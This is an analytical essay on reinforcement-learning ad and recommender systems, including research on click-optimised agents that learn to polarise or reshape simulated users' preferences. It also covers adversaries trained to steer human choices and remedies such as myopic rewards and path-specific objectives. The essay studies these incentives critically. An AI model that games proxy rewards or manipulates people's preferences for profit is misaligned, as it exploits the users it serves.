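Meta has changed much of its advertising system since early 2024. Its central prediction model is now GEM. *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) called it the largest model of its kind in the industry. Meta credits GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate, according to *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026). Meta also has a "Generative Recommender", which uses language models to assess ads and people's preferences instead of scoring every possible ad separately, according to MediaPost's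 *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*.

PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* reports that more than 8 million advertisers use at least one of Meta's AI creative tools, and that the video tool raised conversion rates by over 3% in tests. Meta also sends the ad requests most likely to end in a conversion to its more powerful models, so ads are chosen most carefully for the people who seem readiest to buy.

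Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). Meta therefore gains if its AI's wording brings in more business, but the advertiser is responsible if that wording goes too far.

### Clicks in place of purchases

Most of AdLlama's advertisers ultimately want conversions, but Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because conversions are too rare to give a clear signal. If 3% of viewers click and one click in 50 leads to a purchase, an ad text shown 2,000 times produces about 60 clicks but only 1.2 purchases on average. About 30% of such texts would produce no purchases by chance alone. Getting 60 purchases would take 100,000 showings.

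Rewarding clicks can favour an ad text that sells less. Suppose that, from 100,000 showings each, a plain text gets 3,000 clicks and 60 purchases, while a teasing one gets 3,300 clicks and 53 purchases. AdLlama's reward would be higher for the teasing text. An advertiser who pays by the click would pay for 300 more visits and make seven fewer sales, and several hundred people would have opened a page they didn't want.

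Pinterest's experiments suggest this risk is real. Compared with hand-set weights, when Yang and colleagues included predicted clicks in the reward for campaigns that aimed at conversions, the click-through rate rose by 10.11% but the conversion rate fell by 1.09%. When they rewarded predicted conversions instead, the click-through rate still rose by 8.28%, and the conversion rate rose by 0.28%. These results concern the choice of ads rather than their wording, but they involve the same substitution of clicks for conversions.

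*RELATE* (2026) describes an ad-writing model whose reward includes the conversion rate and the text's quality and diversity. The conversion signal is sparse and delayed, so training needs a special method for assigning credit.

Purchases from single texts are sparse, which is a good reason not to train on them but a weaker reason to leave purchases out of a test that pools the ads of almost 35,000 advertisers, many of them retailers. Comparing total conversions would have shown whether AdLlama's extra clicks led to more purchases.

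No paper on these five systems reports returns, regret or well-being:

| System | Reward in RL training | Main results from live tests |
|---|---|---|
| GR4AD | Predicted income | Revenue, conversion rate, delivery of smaller advertisers' ads |
| GR4AD-X | Predicted income | Revenue |
| GPR | Predicted income, clicks and conversions | Value of goods sold, costs, click and conversion rates |
| Pinterest's agent | Predicted income, clicks and conversions | Revenue, number of ads shown, click and conversion rates |
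| AdLlama | Predicted appeal to clickers, less penalties | Click-through rate, ads and variations created |

GPR's tests come closest to measuring what people spent, and Tencent counts an increase as a success.

### Matching or persuasion

A system can increase the response to ads by matching, which means showing people ads that suit them better, or by persuasion, which means making the same people more likely to accept the same offer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talks about matching. PYMNTS quotes him as promising to show people "more useful things for what you're trying to accomplish".

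A click rate can rise because the ad reaches a more interested audience or because its wording makes people more likely to click. Suppose that 4% of runners and 1% of other people click on an ad for running shoes, and that half the audience are runners. The overall rate is 2.5%. If the platform shows the ad to an audience that is three-quarters runners, the rate rises to 3.25%. New wording that makes everyone in the original audience 30% more likely to click also raises it to 3.25%.

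GR4AD can't change an ad, so its gains come from choosing different ads for people. Some of its results look like better matching. Delivery of ads from small and medium-sized advertisers rose by 17.5%, as one would expect if the system got better at finding people who want unusual products. But the reward counts a match as good only if its expected income is high, and the system could achieve that by finding the people least able to resist a particular sales pitch. The gain from GR4AD-X's use of value came from shifting away from the ads users seemed most likely to respond to and toward those that earned more.

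AdLlama's gain, by contrast, must come largely from the effect of words, because the advertiser supplies the product and the model can't offer people a more suitable one. Some of that effect may be harmless or helpful. Clear wording lets people recognise something they already want, and the imitation model's training examples included rewrites meant to "make clear" or "focus selling point". But exaggeration and false urgency can also attract clicks, and the reward model can't penalise them if they do. Some of the gain may also come from matching, if Meta's delivery system shows each version to the people who like it best.

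Some of the measured response may not be due to the ads. A system that shows shoe ads to people who were about to buy those shoes anyway will record many conversions without influencing anybody. To exclude these conversions, a company has to compare people who could see the ad with a random group who could not. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post from January, reports that the latest model for its "incremental attribution" feature produced 24% more incremental conversions than its standard model. Incremental conversions are those that would not have happened without the ad, so they measure its influence, but they can't show whether the ad told people about something useful or talked them into something they didn't need.

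An experiment could separate the effect of the choice of ads from the effect of their wording by randomly assigning users to the old or new method of choosing ads and, independently, to the old or new texts. If users respond more only under the new method, the system has found better matches between ads and people. If they respond more to the new texts when the choice of ads and the audience stay the same, the wording is responsible. Another group that sees no ads would show how many sales would have happened anyway.

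To find out whether the influence was welcome, the company would have to track what buyers did after the purchase. Suppose the old text leads to 100 purchases and 10 returns, while the new text, shown to an equally large random group, leads to 110 purchases and 14 returns. The return rate rises only from 10% to about 13%, but the new text produced 10 extra purchases and 4 extra returns. If it did not affect the people who would have bought anyway, 40% of the purchases it caused ended in a return.

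Counting returns would still miss buyers who regret a purchase but keep it because sending it back is a nuisance. A survey some weeks later would help, and could ask buyers whether they would make the same purchase again and whether they had gone without anything else to pay for it. Platforms can randomise the ads but often don't handle the order. In those cases the advertiser has the record of returns, so neither can do the calculation alone.

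## Simulated users whose preferences the system can change

The tests at Kuaishou and Meta measured how people responded to ads, so they could not detect changes in what those people wanted. In a simulation, researchers can observe preferences directly because they program the simulated users. They choose a rule for how recommendations change a user's tastes, then test whether a learning system exploits it.

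### Russell's argument

The worry behind these simulations owes much to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which considers an algorithm that a social network uses to maximise clicks. Russell argues that the algorithm can get more clicks, and so bring in more revenue, if it changes people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable instead of just showing them what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would learn to make people more extreme, although nobody had asked it to.

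A system rewarded for clicks gains when the user becomes more likely to click on the best item it can offer. Predictability alone is not enough, since someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. Strong preferences and preferences for plentiful items both make a click more likely.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes Russell's passage and accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but expresses doubt that existing systems do. Changing what people want is hard, so the gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and it would be small compared with the gain from showing people more of what they already like. The post also distinguishes preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on many more of its videos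 without any change in preferences.

Simulations can test only the part of Russell's argument that the post accepts, but that part is worth having precisely.

### From a recommendation to later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans formalise the argument with a causal influence diagram, which maps a decision problem using arrows from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's choices, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. In the ordinary Markov decision process for a recommender, a recommendation Aₜ affects the recorded state Sₜ₊₁, and the reward depends on how that state differs from the one before. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a circle for θ, the user's real interests and opinions, which the system does not record. Their diagram then contains this path:

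Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Today's recommendation changes the user's preferences, which changes how the user responds to the next recommendation and therefore the reward for it. When a path from a choice to a reward runs through some variable, the agent has what the literature calls an instrumental control incentive over that variable. This means only that influencing the variable could affect the reward. The agent gains only if some influence within its power also increases the reward.

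If that condition holds for the user's hidden preferences, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable", which is a property of the problem. They say that a particular trained policy "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations never changed preferences.

The definition of "tampering" is broader than the word suggests. It would also include a music service that plays a newcomer an easy jazz album because people who come to like jazz listen for longer. Whether such influence wrongs anyone depends on which of a person's preferences should count, and the diagram does not represent that.

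Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why some existing safeguards against reward tampering do not carry over to recommenders. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward. A recommender that changes its users alters the transition probabilities, which describe how users behave, but it leaves the reward mechanism unchanged, since a click is still worth 1. Several of the proposed fixes also assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's preferences, which must affect what the system observes because otherwise it could not learn from clicks.

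### Thirty recommendations to five users

To see whether an agent would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small world in which it recommends 30 political posts in a row to one user. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and each click earns a reward of 1. The users begin with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
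|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Another rule makes tampering possible. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Left-wing posts have the same effect on a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing posts, while the centrist user's preferences never change.

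Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers the chance of a click on that post from 0.4 to 0.1, a loss of 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44, which more than makes up for the loss if at least eight such posts follow. An agent that shows only left-wing posts can expect 12 clicks from this user. One that begins with seven right-wing posts can expect 0.7 clicks from them, then 0.75 from each of the remaining 23 posts, for a total of about 18.

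The agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. It had no information about the polarisation rule or the user's opinions, and observed only how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked. With left-wing users it learned a policy with three overlapping phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
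2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although few of them got clicks.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a user who had become much more likely to click on them.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the trained agent on four new users, such as one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and almost nothing else.

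The centrist was the exception and got mainly centrist posts throughout. By definition, an agent exploits tampering if it would have behaved differently had its recommendations not affected preferences. Its recommendations did not affect the centrist's preferences, and it did not use posts to provoke this user. This suggests that the agent showed right-wing posts to left-wing users because of how those posts affected later clicks.

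Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended ten random posts and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate so far. It received about as much reward as the trained agent. They find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarising policy when a less harmful one was nearly as good. But ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.1, three such posts would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking from 0.40 to 0.53, so the crude policy also gained clicks from polarisation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose by never polarising anyone.

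### An effect that the researchers built in

The main objection is that the agent found a weakness that its designers had built into the simulated user. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but they acknowledge simplifying it greatly. The simulated user has no friends, reads nothing else, never gets bored and never leaves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommenders, makes the general point that simulation outcomes depend on modelling choices and on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

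In the simulation, a standard algorithm learned from clicks alone to annoy simulated users first and please them afterwards, although it had no concept of opinion and no reward for changing one. If real users have a weakness of this kind, ordinary training can find it, provided the reward covers enough time for exploiting the weakness to increase the total reward. The simulation is not evidence that social networks polarise people.

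Training is less certain to find this policy on a real platform. The simulation has about 1.9 million possible states, few enough for a computer to visit many times. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep networks that companies use might converge on a harmless one. A real recommender also chooses among millions of items, and any one item probably changes a person's preferences far less than a post in the simulation does. The forum post's point about noise applies here, since a small effect of one video on next month's clicks is hard to separate from everything else that happened that month.

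Some newer simulations do not use a formula for how exposure changes preferences. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to play the users of a film site. In one experiment, the site recommended only action and horror films to 50 simulated users, who rated 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of browsing. Their ratings for those two genres tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages, and their ratings for very different genres tended to fall. But the models may be acting out a familiar idea, because their training data includes human writing about how people come to like what they see often. The experiment also did not test whether an RL agent would exploit the effect.

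Real users can also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a person's opinion lies between −1 and 1. If the person keeps using the service as before, the opinion settles at a weighted average of the original opinion and the one the recommender promotes. For example, if the original opinion is 0.1 and has a weight of 0.7, and the recommender promotes 0.8, the opinion settles at 0.31. A person who gradually uses the service less drifts back to 0.1. An agent would lose part of what it gained by changing such users, but only if they noticed and used the service less.

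### Estimating preference shifts before launch

In the simulations described so far, the researchers knew how users' preferences changed. A company doesn't know this about its own users, and would like to find out before giving a new recommender to millions of them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning it from the records that companies already keep.

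The records contain the lists that people saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network that reads a user's history and outputs a range of possible present preferences, each with a probability. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns those preferences and the next list into a probability for each item on it:

P(item) ∝ exp(β × value of the item to the user)

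The larger β is, the more reliably people pick what they value most. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program runs the recommender to produce a list, samples a simulated choice from that list, adds both to the history and repeats. After many runs, the company has an estimate of how people's preferences would change.

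The next problem is to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid answering this directly. They name a few "safe shifts", courses of change that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as what would have happened if the user had received random recommendations. The new objective is a sum of three scores for the items that the user picks:

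score = value under present preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

If a recommender turns a user who loves cookery programmes into one who loves conspiracy videos, the conspiracy videos score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle, measured in degrees. All users start near 130° and gradually adopt preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see, an idea from economics. Their choices are less random near 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers built in this incentive deliberately, so their simulation is open to the same objection as the political one. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves.

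| Recommender | Value under present preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL got the most engagement by moving nearly all users' preferences to one region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, the items these users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. With the new objective, preferences stayed much closer to the safe shifts. The higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because training maximised that sum, but plots of the users' preferences show the difference clearly.

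Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and ended up below that of the plain myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would notice it. The figure depends on the simulated users and on giving the three terms equal weight, so it doesn't indicate how much engagement a real platform would lose.

A company would also have to rely on the learned model instead of the true users. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged recommenders this way, the model ranked them in the right order. Its estimate for the recommender with the new objective was a sum of 15.15, close to the true 15.52, but its estimate for ordinary RL was 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. A likely reason is that ordinary RL shifts users toward preferences that seldom appear in the records, so the model has little data on them. If so, the estimates are least reliable for the recommenders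 that a company most needs to detect.

The choice model is another weak point because someone has to specify how preferences lead to choices. People click on things they don't value, out of habit or by mistake. If the choice model treats every click as a sign of value, the network will infer that a compulsive user has a strong preference for what they click on.

### Shortening the horizon

A simpler remedy is to reward the system only for immediate clicks. In the example with the strong-left user, provoking the user is never worthwhile if the discount factor is below about 0.88, because the later clicks count for too little. With a discount factor of 0, the agent shows left-wing posts from the start.

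The table above shows one limit of this remedy. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the RL agent, though less far, because people adapt to what they see whether or not the system gains from it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines changes in a learning system's inputs that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want or who its users are, for instance by driving away the people whose clicks are hardest to predict. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to do this is present whenever it would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A discount factor of 0 should keep the incentive hidden.

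They tested this with a game in which an agent cooperates or defects each round, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its choice in the previous round.

| Previous round | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic agent should therefore always defect and earn −0.5 a round, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is like showing a user a less attractive item now so that the user is more responsive later.

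With a plain policy-gradient method and a discount factor of 0, the agents defected as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With this addition, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each one still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate scored better at selection time, so their copies spread.

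Even without selection, myopic Q-learning failed in three of five runs, with agents cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. These agents tried a random action only one time in ten and otherwise tended to repeat their previous action. Cooperation therefore mostly followed cooperation, and defection mostly followed defection, so the agents credited the current action with the effects of the previous one.

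In a simulated news recommender, where users always become more interested in the topics they see, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weaker recommender might miss it.

Companies select among recommenders in a loosely similar way when they keep the winners of A/B tests, although they test far fewer versions and engineers write most of the changes. But failures in the game were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection, which is some reason for concern about a company that runs thousands of tests a year.

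Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", in which agents keep swapping users, so each one inherits users whom another has influenced. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation. A company could do something similar by assigning users to a different version every day. No version would then benefit from having changed its users or be penalized for having annoyed them. Google, by contrast, discovered ads blindness by keeping people in the same group for months. A short horizon removes both the reward for cultivating users and the penalty for wearing them out.

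### Ignoring the gains that come through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon but removes one path from the causal diagram, so that the agent maximises only the reward that does not come from changing a "delicate" part of the world. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what the agent should do to it and easy for the agent to do harm by trying to change it, as with people's political beliefs.

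They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent evaluates each plan as though the person will still be standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

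For the strong-left user, the method would score every later left-wing post as if the chance of a click were still 0.4. Showing a right-wing post would then reduce expected clicks by 0.3 and bring no benefit, even at a discount factor of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger's news simulation. Users' interests drifted less, accuracy was about the same and training took at most 15% longer. In the same simulation, context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the predictions more accurate and users then saw more of the same topics.

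The drift continued under every method, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing an agent's incentive to change users protects them only if the agent's ordinary behaviour does not change them for the worse, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example, the content that most interests a user is also radicalising, so an agent would recommend it even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

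The method also needs more knowledge than a platform is likely to have. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure how much of the reward came through users' preferences, so the designers need a simulation or strong assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, meaning what the agent should have no incentive to change. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the agent build loyalty, because they reasoned that a service may fairly win people over by being good. The distinction between interests and loyalty is less clear for a service that people find hard to stop using.

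### What would have happened anyway

Both Carroll's penalty and Farquhar's objective compare people with what they would have been like otherwise, and the choice of comparison can determine the result. Suppose a person's chance of clicking on a gambling ad rises from 1% to 3% over a year on a platform, but would have risen to 1.5% with random recommendations and to 2.8% with last year's recommender. The increase attributed to the new recommender is 2 percentage points if the baseline is the person's original preferences, 1.5 points if it is random recommendations, and 0.2 points if it is last year's recommender.

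Original preferences are the easiest to defend but the least useful. People change for their own reasons, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system relying on an old model of a user's tastes would serve someone newly interested in politics poorly. The "original" preferences may also be only the earliest on record, recorded after years of earlier recommendations.

A random feed allows preferences to change, but it is hardly a natural baseline. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how preferences would develop in a person who had access to everything and complete control over their own development. They use random recommendations as a stand-in because these at least remove the recommender's influence over the choice of items. The catalogue still matters, because if a third of it promotes gambling, so will a third of a random feed. In their simulation, the random feed moved users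 toward the opposite side of the circle from the RL agent, so the penalty partly rewarded recommenders for moving users that way too.

Farquhar and colleagues list two further options, a policy the designers trust and a rule for how preferences usually develop. Both require the designers to decide beforehand what good influence looks like, which is the question the method was meant to avoid.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that caps how far a system may move a person's preferences from a reference course, both at each step and in total. A cap tolerates small errors in the reference course, and it limits accidental as well as profitable influence. But the paper acknowledges that the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A 14-year-old's tastes may change more in a year than a 50-year-old's do in ten, so a limit that suits one would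 be too loose or too strict for the other.

### When the reward is advertising income

None of these simulations includes advertisements. The agents are rewarded for clicks or engagement, so they favour the preferences that are easiest to satisfy. If the reward is advertising income, the most profitable preferences are the ones advertisers pay for, even when harder to satisfy.

A hypothetical user clicks on 40% of hiking videos and 10% of videos about trading shares. Each click on a hiking video brings in 1 cent from the ads around it, and each click on a trading video brings in 3 cents. Each trading video the user sees raises the chance of a click on the next one by a tenth, up to 40%. The platform recommends 30 videos.

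| Policy | Expected clicks | Expected advertising income |
|---|---|---|
| Only hiking videos | 12.0 | 12.0 cents |
| Only trading videos | 9.2 | 27.5 cents |

An agent rewarded for clicks would show hiking videos however far ahead it plans, because trading videos never become more popular with this user than hiking videos. An agent that maximises only immediate income would also show hiking videos, since the first hiking video is worth 0.4 cents and the first trading video 0.3. An agent that maximises income over the whole session shows trading videos from the start, which gets fewer clicks but makes a hiker interested in trading shares.

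The direction of the shift now depends on ad prices. If outdoor shops outbid stockbrokers, the same agent would not change the user's tastes. Political extremity, which is central to Russell's argument, influences what this agent does only if it affects how people respond to ads, so audits for polarisation could miss the shift entirely.

Such steering requires a far-sighted agent that both chooses the items and receives credit for later advertising income, and neither DEAR nor YouTube's agent did both. Cai and colleagues' model of an ad auction comes closer because it can favour an ad for making the user more likely to click later, and user tampering is by definition learnable in that model.

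If designers treat users' readiness to click on ads as delicate, a path-specific objective stops rewarding the agent for increasing it. As a side effect, the objective also stops penalizing the agent for reducing it, so the agent has less reason to avoid ads that teach people to ignore all ads. Google's penalty for ad blindness works through the same path that this method removes. A company could keep the penalty and remove only the reward, but it would then be deciding which changes in users are good, and would need some basis for that other than income.

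### When the operator wants the shift

The remedies above assume that the designer doesn't want the system to change people, but Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, considers an operator who does. Each simulated user has a political position between −1 and 1. A post fairly close to that position moves it toward the post, and a distant post moves it away. Each click makes the user more engaged and therefore easier to influence. Users who get too many posts they don't like may leave.

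Sparr trained three RL agents that differed only in which clicks earned a reward, and compared them with a hand-written rule that samples different kinds of post and then keeps showing the most popular kind.

| System | Clicks that earn a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | None (no training) | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary agent | All | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising agent | Far left and far right only | 59% | 18% |
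| Depolarising agent | Centre, lean left and lean right only | 51% | 23% |

The polarising agent moved almost everyone who stayed to one of two positions, near −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed users who leaned slightly left or right posts they agreed with, which made them more engaged, and then showed them extreme ones. It did worst with users in the centre, about half of whom quit. The depolarising agent moved users toward the centre in similar steps.

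Sparr regards the lost clicks and users as a strong argument against deploying such agents. But compared with the ordinary agent, the polarising agent lost only one percentage point of clicks and three of users. A slightly higher payment for clicks on extreme posts could make up for that. The thesis has no ads, but its reward has the same form as advertising income, because most of what users see earns nothing and the agent gains by moving people toward the content that does. As in the other simulations, the small losses reflect how easily the simulated users change their minds.

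Research on proactive recommendation openly aims to change users' preferences. *ProRL* (2026) describes an RL method that searches for a series of items leading from a user's history to a target item, which the platform has chosen and the user has never tried. The reward depends on how likely the user is to accept each item in the series, and on how much the whole series increases the chance that the user accepts the target. For example, a platform might show a hiker wildlife photography and then camera reviews before recommending a particular camera.

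Researchers in this field often have benign aims, such as widening people's interests. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) guides users' preferences to give neglected items a fairer share of attention. The method would be the same if the target were the highest bidder's product, and the paper lists effective advertisement placement among the benefits of guiding preferences. It also notes that most earlier work does not make clear how the target is chosen.

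These systems are meant to change users, so an operator has no reason to shorten the system's planning horizon or stop it from earning reward by changing preferences. A cap on influence would still restrict these systems, but only if someone other than the operator imposed it.

*ProRL* estimates its success with a simulated user, an ordinary recommender trained on past interactions. This user is more realistic than Sparr's or Kasirzadeh and Evans's because it is based on real behaviour. But it learned which items people tend to choose after which others, mostly from people who weren't being steered toward a target. It may therefore treat camera reviews as the cause of purchases by hikers who already wanted a camera.

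## Experiments on how far people can be steered

Even a simulated user built from real behaviour may react differently from a person. One way to check this is to train a system against the simulation and then run it on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three short games.

### Three games against a trained adversary

For each game, Dezfouli and colleagues started with records of people playing without an adversary. They used these to train a small neural network, the learner model, to predict a player's next choice from what had happened so far. They then trained an RL agent, the adversary, against the learner model, because training it on people would have taken far too long. The adversary was rewarded when the model made the choices the researchers wanted players to make. Finally, they tested the adversary on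 new players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In the first game, the player repeatedly chooses one of two squares, and a smiling or sad face shows whether the choice earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay. It tries to get the player to favour one square, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The learner model was based on records of 484 people from an earlier study. The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time.

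The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It tended to put them on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Suppose the player has an 80% chance of choosing the target whenever the target has a reward, and a 10% chance of choosing the other square whenever that one has a reward. The player then collects about 20 rewards from the target and two or three from the other square, although both squares had rewards equally often.

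The adversary did better against the learner model, which chose the target 76% of the time, than against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. An adversary trained against a Q-learning formula got that formula to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model of human players to choose it only 58% of the time. This matters more for simulations of recommender users, because a policy that exploits a hand-written user model may work much less well on real users.

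The second game tests self-control. Players press the space bar when they see a common symbol and do nothing when they see a rare one, which appears in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it got no information about how the player was doing. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. Both averages exclude anyone with 32 or more errors. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people were more likely to make errors, but it kept them spread out. A cluster at the end would probably have made players more alert.

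In the third game, the player receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can invest any part of it with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The adversary played the partner. One version, rewarded for its own earnings, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, rewarded for keeping its total earnings equal to the player's, played 155 people and ended with a smaller gap than the random partner did.

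The selfish partner succeeded with real people by using a strategy similar to that of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which gave up clicks early to gain more later.

The first game also partly resembles ad placement. Meituan's agent kept the overall share of ads near a target and gained by choosing where to place them, much as the adversary gained by choosing when each square gave a reward. A platform could copy the training method too, because it needs only records of past behaviour, and platforms have far more of those than the experiment used.

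Most of the differences between these games and a feed make steering harder in a feed. Players had no earlier attachment to either square and only a few cents at stake. They chose between two options, and the adversary decided whether each choice was rewarded, whereas a recommender can't decide whether someone enjoys a video. The experiments also recorded only choices, and nobody checked whether players still favoured the target square an hour later. The results are therefore good evidence that RL can steer what people do, but no evidence that it changes what they want.

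### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms followed people for longer. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

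From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform gave these clips a boost for a random 10% of its users:

score = usual score + b, between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user has received one reminder

The constant b made a reminder more likely to reach the feed. Since the boost stopped after one reminder, it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 boosted users with 100,000 others, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the boosted users received a reminder, versus 2.3% of the others.

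The boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, though some of those weekly estimates are only marginally significant. After that, it was indistinguishable from the other group's.

The increase during the campaign is well established. The daily analysis overstates its precision because it treats eight days from one person as eight independent observations. But in a separate analysis with one figure per user for the week, total use rose 2.07% (95% confidence interval about 1.2% to 2.9%).

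If the whole difference came from people who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by 93%. One short clip about going to bed seems unlikely to have caused this increase by itself.

### Whether the recommender learned or the users did

Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated. Their model of this has two parts. The recommender combines its old estimate of a preference with new evidence:

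new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

Here ω is between 0 and 1 and grows as the evidence becomes more informative. The recommender changes the feed only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold, because updates take resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a user's ideal share of celebrity videos at 2%, the true figure is 6%, and the threshold is 1 percentage point. The feed contains too few celebrity videos for ordinary viewing to correct the error. With ω at 0.1, the estimate moves only to 2.4% and the feed stays the same. A campaign that raises ω to 0.5 moves the estimate to 4%, and the feed changes.

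Several results fit this account better than plain persuasion. Use stayed higher after the boost ended. The mix of recommended videos also changed in the following eight weeks. Games videos' share of the feed was 3.9% higher in relative terms (about 4.1% instead of 3.9%), while the share of car videos was 1.8% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live-streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, gained no viewing time.

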